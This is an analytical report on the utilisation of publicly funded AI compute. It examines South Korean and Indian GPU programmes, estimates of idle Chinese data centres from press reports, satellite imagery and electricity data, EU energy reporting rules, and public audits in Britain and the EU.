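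Part of the increase may have come from a few large users. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, reported that the government would give each of the three remaining foundation-model teams GPU time worth about 40 billion won in the second half of the year, roughly the price of renting 1,000 GPUs for six months. Training a foundation model can keep hundreds of GPUs busy for weeks, so these teams could raise the national average on their own. If their 3,000 GPUs ran at 60 per cent in September, all the others averaged 48 per cent; if they ran at 80 per cent, the others averaged 39. Separate figures for the teams, universities and smaller companies would show whether the universities and smaller companies had also increased their use.

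The ministry also reassigned 2,232 GPUs to companies, universities and institutes. It had set these aside for the foundation-model teams, but they stood unused before August. They made up more than a fifth of the state's total, so including them while they were unused would noticeably lower the monthly averages.

한 also reported that use took about five months after allocation to reach roughly 50 per cent. If the five months began in February, use reached that level in July and the rate had almost stopped rising by September. If they began in April, use reached that level in September and the rate could still be rising. The figures for the months in between would show which is correct.

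### The ministry's reply

The ministry told Nam and Han that it was still checking the details of the rented GPUs and could not yet give specific causes or a position. It said that rates vary widely with users' circumstances, so it is hard to judge from the numbers alone.

An official said that the ministry had allocated all the GPUs it had bought, that they were in use, and that practically none were left over. Research projects need GPUs at different times, so an allocated GPU may not run for a while. The official wanted to distinguish this from a GPU that is idle because the ministry has not allocated it. In its answers to Choi, the ministry added that even skilled users reach a utilisation rate of only 50 to 60 per cent. It did not tell 남 and 한 specifically how it calculates the rate.

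The statement about allocation is roughly correct. *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* (최, 2026) gives NIPA's total of 10,456 GPUs installed and allocated, while Telecompaper gives 10,104 as allocated to projects. The difference is 40 H200s and 312 B200s, or 3.4 per cent of the total. These may be spares, or the two counts may have different dates. But Kim and Choi were mainly asking about use, which full allocation doesn't establish.

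Judging by the remark about skilled users, the undefined rate is most likely some form of device activity, such as the share of time in which a program was running on the GPU. It is unlikely to be model FLOPs utilisation, because Meta achieved only 38 to 43 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1. It probably isn't occupancy either. The call for users that the ministry and NIPA issued on 1 April 2026 offers H200 and B200 servers, and a project with a server to itself would have an occupancy of 100 per cent.

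If so, 51.5 per cent is fairly ordinary, falling between the 47 to 48 per cent for Perlmutter's best-used job sizes and the 61 per cent that Lei and colleagues found for longer jobs at a university. The result for the rented GPUs resembles that for Polaris, where about 75 per cent of jobs kept their GPUs active for half the time or less. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that March's 26.8 per cent was low and that September's rate was not. If the ministry was instead measuring occupancy, 51.5 per cent would be poor compared with the 80 per cent that Argonne considers acceptable.

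### Were half the GPUs unused?

Telecompaper's headline says that half of the government-backed GPUs "remain unused". It is based on a figure of 51.8 per cent in use from the news agency Newsis, which is only 0.3 percentage points above the ministry's average rate of use for the same month. That figure is probably also an average, perhaps with a different cut-off date or total, although a count of GPUs in use could have come that close by coincidence. If it is an average, there is no evidence that anyone counted some 4,870 idle GPUs.

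Different patterns of use can produce the same average. Half the GPUs could have been busy all month while the rest were unused, or every GPU could have run for about twelve and a half hours a day. In the first case, the ministry could take back the unused GPUs without interrupting anyone. In the second, taking any back would interrupt somebody's work, so it would be better to let projects share GPUs. Actual use was probably somewhere in between, as with the rented GPUs, which were spread across all three bands.

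The number of GPUs with no activity in a whole month would settle the question. The ministry should be able to produce it, at least for the national projects. Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government's plan, says the ministry would check use every month and reclaim GPUs from projects that fell short of their plans. Until that number is public, it is safer to say that about half of the available GPU time went unused, though this assumes the rate measures time.

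### Suggested causes in South Korea

The ministry's explanation about research schedules fits the way the national projects began. Shin & Kim describe how the government chose 52 projects from 121 proposals and planned to hand out 2,832 GPUs from April as each project started. It expected some projects to start late and intended to lend their GPUs to other users for short periods. Use in such a programme would start low and rise later, as it did for the bought GPUs. The explanation fits the rented GPUs less well, because the share below 50 per cent was almost the same in both years. Gaps between experiments would also lower average use permanently, because with more than 200 projects, some will be between experiments in any month.

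Another possible cause, according to 남 and 한, is that some projects received more GPUs than they needed. This is plausible because the bought GPUs are free for universities and research institutes and cost companies 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily. Teams therefore lose little money by keeping idle GPUs, and may not get them back if they return them. Confirming this cause would require comparing what each project requested, received and used, and the public figures don't include such a comparison.

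Training a model on many GPUs takes engineers who can divide the work across the GPUs, and small companies and university laboratories often lack them. 남 and 한 cite a 2023 survey of 2,354 South Korean companies with AI businesses, in which 81.9 per cent agreed that they were short of staff. The companies rated the shortage of AI staff at 4.25 out of 5 as an obstacle to their business, and the shortage of AI infrastructure and computing at 3.62. The survey predates the GPU purchase and wasn't about the users of those GPUs. If skilled users reach 50 to 60 per cent, as the ministry's figures indicate, training everyone else to the same level would raise September's average of 51.5 by at most eight or nine points. Lack of skill could explain much more of the low rate in March.

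NIPA's plans for 2027 suggest that some users weren't ready. According to 최, the agency will check in advance whether applicants have their training data and staff, and will favour those who can start training immediately. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from an agency that holds the usage data. 이 (2026) reports in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* that NIPA also plans to reclaim GPUs whose use stays below 20 per cent for two months in a row.

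The country may also have too few users for so many GPUs. In February 2026, Hwang reported that the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association had warned that effective demand was too small for the scale of the infrastructure. There is some evidence against this, as ministries proposed more than twice as many national projects as the government accepted, and the official call of 1 April describes computing resources as still insufficient. Average use in March was 26.8 per cent, but there could still be a shortage because other applicants can't use idle GPUs that the ministry has already allocated. However, applications for free or very cheap GPUs are likely to overstate the need for them.

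South Korea keeps a more informative record for neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed to run neural networks. The government supports domestic NPUs through a separate scheme and tracks the stage each project has reached. Of the 201 NPUs allocated in 2025, 26 were running AI services, 37 were at the stage of optimising a model and 89 were at the stage of converting a model to run on the chip. The other 49 must have been at the earlier stages of selecting or analysing a model. Of the 105 allocated in 2026, 23 were at selection, 69 at analysis and 13 at conversion. These stages don't measure how much the chips are used. A similar record for GPUs could separate projects that were waiting for data from those that were writing code or had finished training, which would test several of these explanations directly.

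### India: reports of low use

In March 2026, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* reported that users were taking up only a fifth of the GPUs on the IndiaAI Compute Portal, where start-ups and researchers apply for subsidised time. It attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and the limited finances of the companies using the portal.

A fifth could mean about 7,600 GPUs, if the total is the 38,231 that a minister reported to parliament that month, or about 3,500, if it is the 17,300 that companies had installed by June 2025. "Use" could also mean that the programme had allocated a GPU, that a company was charging for it, or that it was running computations.

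In October a senior government official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Officials normally have reason to present their programme as popular, which makes the statement somewhat more credible. But the official was explaining why the government would let cloud companies sell capacity abroad, as they had requested, and low demand at home was the main argument for it. The remark may also have been about the Indian market as a whole. Both accounts describe use as low, but they don't give enough detail to check the rate.

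For *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) interviewed executives, consultants and researchers whose comments support some of the suggested causes. The consultant Abhijeet Kate said that the subsidy usually covers 40 to 60 per cent of the cost. The average approved project has about 39,300 GPU-hours, which would cost the user about 2.6 million rupees at the subsidised price of 65 rupees an hour. That could deter a small start-up. Price is a poor explanation for low use in South Korea, where the bought GPUs are free or nearly free, but this also gives users little reason to return idle ones.

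Kate also said that leases last at most seven days, which is risky for companies that need longer to adapt a model. Larger requests go through an additional review, so the projects that would use the most GPUs may wait longest. The people making these complaints would benefit from cheaper and easier access, but the rules they describe would plausibly reduce use.

There is weaker evidence that the hardware does not match users' needs. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that a major portion of the GPUs are better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones. But H100s and H200s, which companies elsewhere use to train large models, made up 77 per cent of the 18,693 GPUs in the first bidding round. Later rounds may have had a different mix, and companies may not have installed everything they offered. According to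 Kate, more than 60 per cent of the start-ups requesting access want GPUs for running models, so the hardware Subbarao describes would suit most of them.

### India: 9.3 million GPU-hours

The official figures invite a simple calculation. As *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports, the government told the lower house of parliament in August 2026 that it had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. The 38,231 GPUs in the March announcement could supply about 334.9 million GPU-hours in a year of 8,760 hours, so

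9.318 million / (38,231 × 8,760) ≈ 2.8 per cent.

This result counts all sanctioned hours, including those of any project that never starts, so it is not a utilisation rate. The period is also unclear, because the government approved the projects at different times and some may have longer than a year to use their hours. The table shows how much the result changes with the period and the number of GPUs.

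| GPUs counted | Period | GPU-hours they could supply | Sanctioned hours as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,231 onboarded | 18 months | 502.4 million | 1.9% |
| 38,231 onboarded | 12 months | 334.9 million | 2.8% |
| 38,231 onboarded | 6 months | 167.5 million | 5.6% |
| 17,300 installed by June 2025 | 12 months | 151.5 million | 6.1% |
| 17,300 installed by June 2025 | 6 months | 75.8 million | 12.3% |

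Even the highest of these figures is well below the one-fifth that Telecomlive reported. If a fifth of the 38,231 GPUs ran continuously, they would use all the sanctioned hours in 51 days. The difference may arise because the 9.318 million hours leave out some of the largest users. The government's reply lists 20 proposals for foundation models separately from the 237 projects and doesn't make clear whether the sanctioned hours include them. One team training on 2,000 GPUs for half a year would need about 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as were sanctioned for all 237 projects together.

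The government had approved 190 projects by March and 237 by August, or about nine more a month. If each new project gets the average of 39,300 GPU-hours, a month's approvals would occupy roughly 500 GPUs for a month. This estimate also leaves out foundation models if the government counts them separately, and new projects may be larger or smaller than earlier ones. Still, the approval rate would have to be many times higher for ordinary projects to use tens of thousands of GPUs.

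A real utilisation rate needs a numerator and a denominator from the same period:

rate of use = GPU-hours that approved projects consumed / GPU-hours that installed GPUs were available to the programme.

The companies' invoices should supply the numerator of the utilization rate. To calculate the denominator, the government would need a dated list of installed GPUs, with the hours when each was out of service or reserved for other customers.

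Suppose companies had 25,000 GPUs installed throughout a 30-day month, enough for 18 million GPU-hours, and invoiced 1.8 million hours to the programme. The programme would have used 10 per cent of the hours available on the country's empanelled hardware. If the companies had reserved half the hours for commercial customers, it would have used 20 per cent of the hours open to it. Both rates are useful as long as the government states which one it is reporting. The invoices will become less useful for measuring use once the government buys five years of GPU time in advance, because it will then pay for hours whether or not anyone uses them.

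### How much parliamentary questions can reveal

Kim's and Choi's requests produced the most detailed public evidence on either country's programme. A ministry can ignore a journalist's question more easily than a request from the committee that examines its budget. According to 박, Choi also published his questions and supporting documents by date, so others can more easily compare the ministry's answers with later ones.

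The average for March became public only in mid-October, six and a half months after the month ended, although the ministry had planned to check the national projects' use every month from April. Someone who had seen the 26.8 per cent figure in April could have asked why the GPUs were idle while they still had most of their working life left.

Members also choose which figures to emphasise. Using Kim's figures for 2025, a critic can say that 71.5 per cent of the rented GPUs ran below 50 per cent utilisation, or that 94 per cent ran below 80 per cent. A minister could reply that the share of heavily used GPUs rose by more than half in 2026, from 5.8 to 9.2 per cent. All of these statements are correct, and readers can judge them because Kim released the whole distribution. For the bought GPUs, only averages are public.

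The government can choose which measure to report in a written answer. The Indian reply gives hours sanctioned rather than hours used, and a member who asks only about "progress" or "support" is likely to get a similar figure. Neither parliament's figures come with a definition of use, and members can't see the logs to work one out. The figures also pass from the operators through an agency and a ministry before they reach parliament, so an operator's mistake can easily go uncorrected.

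It would help if members asked for more precise figures for each scheme and month: the number of GPUs installed, the GPU-hours available to users, the GPU-hours in which a program was running, and the number of GPUs that were idle all month. In South Korea, the last figure would show how many GPUs the ministry could reassign without stopping anyone's work. In India, the first two would provide the missing denominator for a usage rate.

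## Estimates from outside: the press, satellite images and electricity

When Chinese local governments promote their AI data centres, they tend to publish the investment, the number of racks and chips, and the theoretical peak speed, according to Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026). These figures don't measure how much the centres are used, so outsiders rely on press reports, satellite images and electricity data to judge that.

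Two figures from the press are repeated especially often: that Chinese data centres are 20 to 30 per cent used, and that up to 80 per cent of new capacity is idle. They have different origins and may measure different things, although they look like the same finding because a centre that is 20 per cent used is 80 per cent idle.

### The 20 to 30 per cent figure

In July 2025, the news agency Reuters published an estimated load of 20 to 30 per cent for data centres in China, but accounts differ on which centres the estimate covers. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that "many" were idle or running at that load. Guancha reports that people who spoke to Reuters estimated this load for some centres, and The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* applies it to some centres in western China. None of these accounts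 defines load or separates GPUs from ordinary servers, so the range can't be compared with the occupancy or device activity of a research cluster.

*"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarises a report by the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily on an AI centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Equipment filled less than half the racks, the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent of capacity, and operating costs exceeded 30 million yuan a year. If all the racks were meant to hold similar servers, less than 15 per cent of the planned capacity was in use (0.5 × 0.3). Guancha adds that the centre was built for about 1,000 accelerator cards. This is only one site, and the newspaper presented it as a warning, so it may be worse than most.

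The research institute of the Chinese server maker Inspur estimates that average utilisation of AI centres across China is about 30 per cent. Guancha cited this estimate in July 2026 and Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) cited it in September, but neither explains how or when the institute calculated it. The repeated figure therefore does not show that utilisation stayed the same over the summer.

The most informative national figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Huxiu reports CAICT's estimate that AI facilities supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and that users consumed 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 per cent. A card-hour is one accelerator card for one hour, much like a GPU-hour. Unlike the other figures, this estimate includes the hours used, the hours supplied and the period covered.

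However, only about 434,000 cards would be needed to supply 3.8 billion card-hours in a year. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) cites market data showing that China bought more than 2.7 million accelerator cards in 2024. The count therefore probably leaves out most of the country's AI chips, perhaps because technology companies use them internally. It is also unclear whether a "used" hour means that a customer held the card or that the card was computing.

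### The 80 per cent figure

TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats a claim that up to 80 per cent of China's new data centre capacity was unused. It attributes the claim to a report in MIT Technology Review, which relied on local sources. The figure is a maximum and covers only recently built capacity, some of which would have been empty anyway while operators installed equipment and looked for customers.

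People who repeat the estimate can easily drop both limits. According to Guancha, the bank JP Morgan later repeated an estimate that as many as 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle. That figure covers a much larger group, including web hosting, ordinary cloud services and supercomputers, and Guancha objected to giving one figure for all of them.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers | What was measured |
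|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% used | People who spoke to Reuters, July 2025 | Some data centres | "Load", not defined |
| Under 30% used | Science and Technology Daily | One western AI centre | Servers already installed |
| About 30% used | Inspur's research institute | AI centres nationwide | Computing power, not defined |
| 36.8% used | CAICT, for 2025 | Probably a minority of China's AI chips | Card-hours |
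| Up to 80% idle | Local sources, through MIT Technology Review | New data centre capacity | Not defined |

Guancha lists five things that people in the industry may mean by utilisation: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of that equipment switched on, how heavily the GPUs are used, how much useful training they complete, and how much of the capacity earns money. A centre with full racks but only one small customer would score 100 per cent on the first measure and close to zero on the last.

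Reports differ even on the government's target. The Strategist describes a policy goal of at least 60 per cent utilisation. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, describes a goal of getting at least 60 per cent of data centres online, which a country could meet even if every centre were almost unused.

Averages also hide the wide variation in load that CAICT found between centres. It found the most room for improvement at those led by local governments or state-owned companies. But it reports that a centre in Ningbo has been more than 80 per cent used since it opened in January 2023, and that one in the small city of Lichuan passed 80 per cent within three months of starting a new service. CAICT presents both as success stories, so they are no more typical than the half-empty centre in the west.

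### Cancelled projects and the explanations for low use

Reuters also found that China had scrapped more than 100 data centre projects in 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware, about six times the monthly rate in 2023, when it scrapped 11. The cancellations show that investors and officials expected less demand or that approval had become harder, but they are not evidence that existing centres were empty, because a cancelled project has no machines to stand idle. State spending on data centres still rose in 2024, to $3.4 billion.

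As early as September 2024, Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* summarised investigations by Chinese media, which blamed the idle data centres on overbuilding, a lack of technical skill and overestimates of demand.

Many centres are far from their customers because the government's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy encouraged construction in the west, where land and electricity are cheap. Irene and Nick argue that planners overvalued cheap power. They cite an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, also of ChinaTalk, that electricity is only about 5 per cent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility, because chips and construction cost far more. Distance also slows responses, and many western centres missed the 20-millisecond target for delay. The delay matters more for answering users' questions than for training a model, when nobody is waiting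 for a reply.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because some remote cities have attracted large customers. Huxiu gives the example of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing. It reports 1.2 gigawatts online there in 2025 and 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026, but only the later figure includes planned sites, so working capacity probably grew much less than tenfold.

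The chips are another obstacle, because most AI programs were written for Nvidia's CUDA software, and a customer who moves to a centre with Chinese chips may have to rewrite and retune those programs. Guancha notes that a poorly connected cluster of 1,000 cards can deliver less than a well-tuned cluster of 200. Centres with different chips are also hard to combine into one service, so spare capacity in one city may be of little use to a customer in another.

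Many local centres were planned in 2023 and 2024 for companies that would train their own large models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, more companies wanted to adapt or run an existing model, which needs different equipment and a quicker connection.

Local governments' incentives help explain why they kept building. According to Huxiu, officials are judged on investment, racks and theoretical computing power, whereas companies care about card-hours and the cost of running a model. An official can therefore meet every target with a centre that has no customers. CAICT likewise describes a habit of putting construction before operation, though it believes this is changing. These explanations overlap, and without usage records for individual centres, outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributed.

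### Rising demand in 2026

Demand for AI computing in China has grown quickly. China Telecom's research institute forecast that the country would use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no card in the company's cloud was idle, according to Huxiu. Both companies sell computing and benefit if it seems scarce. But Chinese technology companies are also paying to rent and build capacity in South-East Asia, which they would have less reason to do if suitable chips were plentiful at home.

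This demand has not filled every centre. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports a shortage of advanced capacity while some lower- and mid-tier capacity is underused. In November, the Shanghai computing executive Zheng Zheng told a conference that surplus and shortage existed at the same time (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, also describe high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They sell a database of Chinese data centres and point out that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

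Supply has grown quickly too. China had nearly 150 working AI centres in late 2024 and more than 500 by June 2026, if the two counts use the same definition, so total use could have more than doubled without raising the average utilisation rate. There seem to be no consistently calculated annual figures to show whether that rate has risen.

### What satellite images show

Satellite images let an outsider check a site without asking its owner. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, treats them as one of several layers of independent verification. The images show buildings, substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If analysts know how much heat the equipment can remove, they can estimate the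 largest load the building could support.

The research group Epoch AI used this method at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei is a private company, but the method would work the same way at a state-funded site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe a campus of three zones with nearly identical buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips and left it out. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling. The table shows how the published figures fit together.

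| Step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the cooling can support | Type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings | 286 MW |
| Allowance for empty racks | 286 × 0.76 | about 217 MW |
| Buildings already operating | Leaves out one building of about 46 MW | 170 MW |
| Chips in those buildings | Huawei's estimated sales, with four months from sale to installation | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
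| Performance | Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 | 81,000 H100 equivalents |

The power and chip figures can be checked against each other. According to heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, a Huawei system with 384 910C chips draws around 560 kilowatts, which works out to about 1.46 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 170 megawatts would supply about 116,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's total of 113,000.

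Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the top is almost four times the bottom. If a government had paid for the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, it could not tell from an estimate like this whether half of them were missing, but it could tell if the announced site had no building able to cool that many.

The step closest to measuring use relies on a reported figure rather than the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) explains that the 76 per cent is a rack occupancy rate reported for the whole Horinger development area. An outside estimate can therefore still depend on a figure from the people it is meant to check. If only half the racks at Huawei's site were full, the estimate would fall from 81,000 to about 53,000.

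### Signs that a building is running

Epoch AI also looked for evidence that the buildings were operating. Satellites record different colours a moment apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Analysts saw these traces on three of the four buildings, and one image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In March 2026, one of the buildings had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane was still over it. By 12 May, its fans were moving and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI classed it as operational.

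The fourth building was structurally complete by June 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to operate until December, allowing three months to install servers after an official completion filing in September. A count of finished buildings in June would therefore have included one with no working computers.

Moving fans are better evidence that a facility is operating than a finished roof is, but they don't show how much work the computers are doing. GPUs give off heat even when idle, so some fans may turn in a building with no users. The number of fans running also depends on the weather and on how the operator controls the cooling, and vapour is easier to see in cold air. An image shows only one moment, and as of November, Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Horinger was from 20 August. Images are therefore much better at ruling out large-scale use than at confirming it.

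### Estimating load from an electricity bill

An electricity meter records consumption all month, and a busy GPU draws much more power than an idle one, so meter readings can help show how much a facility is used. They are also a useful check on the machine logs, because the utility rather than the operator reads the meter.

The calculation has to separate computing from cooling and other overheads. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by the computing equipment. China's largest computing facilities averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Let *E* be the electricity on the bill, *h* the hours in the month, *I* the power of the computing equipment when every GPU is idle, and *F* its power when every GPU is at full draw.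 Then

load = (*E* / (*h* × PUE) − *I*) / (*F* − *I*).

This shows where average power draw falls between idle and full power. A hypothetical site might have 1,000 GPUs like those in Argonne's Polaris, which each draw about 50 watts when idle and at most 400. If processors, memory, fans and networking add a constant 150 watts per GPU, the equipment draws 200 kilowatts when idle and 550 at full power.

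If the site uses 300,000 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, its average draw is 417 kilowatts. Dividing by the PUE of 1.34 leaves 311 kilowatts for the computing equipment, so the load is (311 − 200) / (550 − 200), or about 32 per cent. An outsider would have to guess the PUE and the power of the other equipment, and the result is sensitive to both.

| PUE | Other equipment, per GPU | Estimated load |
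|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 150 W | 32% |
| 1.2 | 150 W | 42% |
| 1.5 | 150 W | 22% |
| 1.34 | 100 W | 46% |
| 1.34 | 200 W | 17% |
| 1.2 | 100 W | 56% |
| 1.5 | 200 W | 8% |

The same bill is therefore consistent with a load anywhere from 8 to 56 per cent. A funder could narrow this range by metering the computing equipment separately and recording its power draw while no jobs are running. If that meter were accurate to 2 per cent and the idle and full draws were known, the range would be about 30 to 34 per cent.

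Even an exact load figure doesn't measure occupancy. Jobs held 94.7 per cent of Polaris in 2024, but on average they raised its power draw only about a seventh of the way from idle to full. If jobs held every GPU at the invented site and drew power at that same level, the site would use about 241,000 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 193,000 if it had no users. An outsider who guessed the PUE slightly wrong could easily mistake a fully occupied site for an empty one, or the reverse.

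Very low and very high electricity bills are more informative than those in between. Even with no cooling overhead and only 100 watts of other equipment per GPU, 1,000 idle GPUs would use 108,000 kilowatt-hours in a month. A bill for 50,000 kilowatt-hours would be strong evidence that many were switched off or had never arrived. A bill for 500,000 would suggest that the GPUs were busy, but it wouldn't show whose work they were doing or whether it was useful.

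Officials may already hold data on electricity use. The Strategist reports that in November 2025 China introduced electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent for data centres with Chinese chips. An authority that pays part of a site's power bill should know how much electricity the site used, and could compare that with the number of chips the operator claims to run.

### China's national electricity figures

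Electricity use also provides a rough check on the claim about idle data centres. Guancha reports that China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of 19.4 gigawatts. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts of capacity in September 2026. If that figure covers only computing equipment, and the PUE was 1.34, the equipment drew about 60 per cent of that capacity on average. The two sources may cover different sites, and idle servers also use power, but the result is hard to reconcile with 80 per cent of all China's data centres being idle.

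It doesn't contradict the narrower claim about new AI centres. The invented site would draw about 0.74 megawatts at full power, including cooling. Five hundred centres of that size would draw 0.37 gigawatts, or 2 per cent of the national average, so the total would not change noticeably if they all stood empty.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024) reports that 8.1 million standard racks used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of 2.1 kilowatts each. Dividing the 2025 total by the 13.73 million racks in service at the end of that year gives 1.4 kilowatts, a fall of a third. But many of those racks entered service during the year. Dividing by CAICT's June 2025 count of 10.85 million instead gives 1.8 kilowatts, a fall of only about 15 per cent.

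### Energy reporting in the European Union

EU reporting rules could supply better data. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires annual reports from data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power of at least 500 kilowatts. A 2024 regulation requires the reports to include the installed power, the electricity used by the whole site and by its computing equipment, water use and reused heat. Operators first had to report by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May each year. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

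These figures give an average load. If a site has 2 megawatts of computing equipment and that equipment used 8.76 million kilowatt-hours in a year, it drew 1 megawatt on average, or 50 per cent of the installed power. As with a monthly bill, this includes power drawn by idle equipment, so the GPUs could have done much less than half the work they were capable of. Operators don't have to report GPU occupancy or device activity.

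The reports also cover whole data centres. If the hypothetical 1,000-GPU cluster were part of a site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment, running it at full power for a year instead of leaving it idle would raise the site's consumption by only about 3 million kilowatt-hours, out of a possible 88 million. A change in another customer's workload could easily hide an increase that small.

Outsiders can't make this calculation for most sites from the EU's database, which publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual centres confidential. But a funder can ask its operator directly. The operator already has to measure the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a funding agreement could require monthly readings from a separate meter on the public cluster.

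## Audits and commissioned evaluations

Auditors can demand records of what journalists and satellite analysts have to estimate. The type of examination determines whether they look at how much the GPUs are used. A financial audit checks whether a public body spent money lawfully and recorded it correctly. A performance audit examines whether the spending achieved its purpose at a reasonable cost. An evaluation also examines whether a programme worked, but the department responsible for the programme sets the questions and commissions the work, often from a consultancy.

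| | Financial audit | Performance audit | Commissioned evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The law and auditing standards | The audit office | The department |
| Access to records | Legal right | Legal right | Whatever the department and operator supply |
| Usual evidence | Contracts, invoices, payments, lists of assets | The same, plus business cases, interviews and performance data | Surveys, interviews and programme data |
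| Machine logs | Mainly if payments depend on use | If the auditor asks for them | If the contract provides for it |

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which is independent of the government and reports to parliament, carries out both kinds of audit. The National Audit Act 1983 gives it a right to see the documents it reasonably needs for a performance audit, but does not allow it to question the merits of a policy. It could therefore conclude that the government bought a supercomputer too late, but not that the policy of buying one was wrong.

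The purchase of a GPU can pass a financial audit even if the GPU has been idle since delivery, because the buyer may have followed every rule and recorded the right price. Whether an auditor needs usage data depends on how the government pays. If it pays by the hour used, as India has done, an auditor testing an invoice for 10,000 GPU-hours has to look at the record of those hours. If it buys the time in advance, as India now plans to, an auditor can confirm the payment without usage data.

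### The European Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, carries out a financial audit of EuroHPC JU every year. It gives an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable and whether the transactions behind them were legal. A favourable opinion is good evidence that EuroHPC JU paid for its supercomputers properly, but the opinion does not depend on how much researchers use them.

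The Court's audit also covers only the EU's share of the cost, while national audit offices are responsible for what the host countries pay. All of these auditors could do their jobs well without any of them examining the use of the whole machine.

The Court also carries out performance audits. In a 2024 special report, it found that the EU did not systematically monitor investment in AI. This is a more basic weakness than a missing utilisation rate, because a funder that doesn't track its investments has no complete list of machines to check for use. But the finding predates most of the 19 AI factories, so it isn't evidence of how well the EU monitors them now.

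### Britain's 13-month gap

The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) is a performance audit of how the science department (DSIT) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, pay for shared facilities such as laboratories, ships and supercomputers. UKRI spent £1.17 billion on these facilities in 2024–25.

The audit's main finding on computing was that both bodies were too slow to replace ARCHER2, the national supercomputer for general science. The NAO also concluded that they had no overall strategy for computing until recently. ARCHER2 has fallen behind machines in other countries, and in March 2026 the NAO expected it to close 13 months before its successor could start. UKRI believed it could limit the gap's effect on researchers. The successor may cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years.

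An operator's annual report could easily omit a failure like this. ARCHER2 could be available for 99 per cent of its last year and its successor for 99 per cent of its first, even though the country had no national supercomputer for the 13 months between them. Operators report only on machines that exist, so someone has to review the whole programme to find the gap.

By contrast, the NAO found that the two bodies moved quickly to set up the National Quantum Computing Centre, which has a ten-year budget of at least £287 million. But it also found that UKRI had accepted unrealistic risk assessments for some earlier projects and had fixed their budgets before anyone understood the costs well.

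The NAO found that UKRI has a general framework for monitoring and evaluation but has issued no specific guidance on monitoring the performance of research infrastructure, so the facilities the NAO studied monitored it differently. The NAO praised a quarterly reporting template one research council had developed for a network of creative-industry laboratories. DSIT told the NAO that the lack of a consistent approach made it harder to understand the country's facilities as a whole and to report publicly on their impact. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, asks its two leadership computing centres the same questions every year.

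The NAO's key findings do not include a rate of use for any supercomputer. Some of its figures come from the bodies it was auditing. For example, 58 per cent of current projects in UKRI's main infrastructure fund reported that no major issue threatened their results. The NAO compared such statements with business cases and other documents, but an auditor with a legal right to inspect records has not necessarily recalculated every number.

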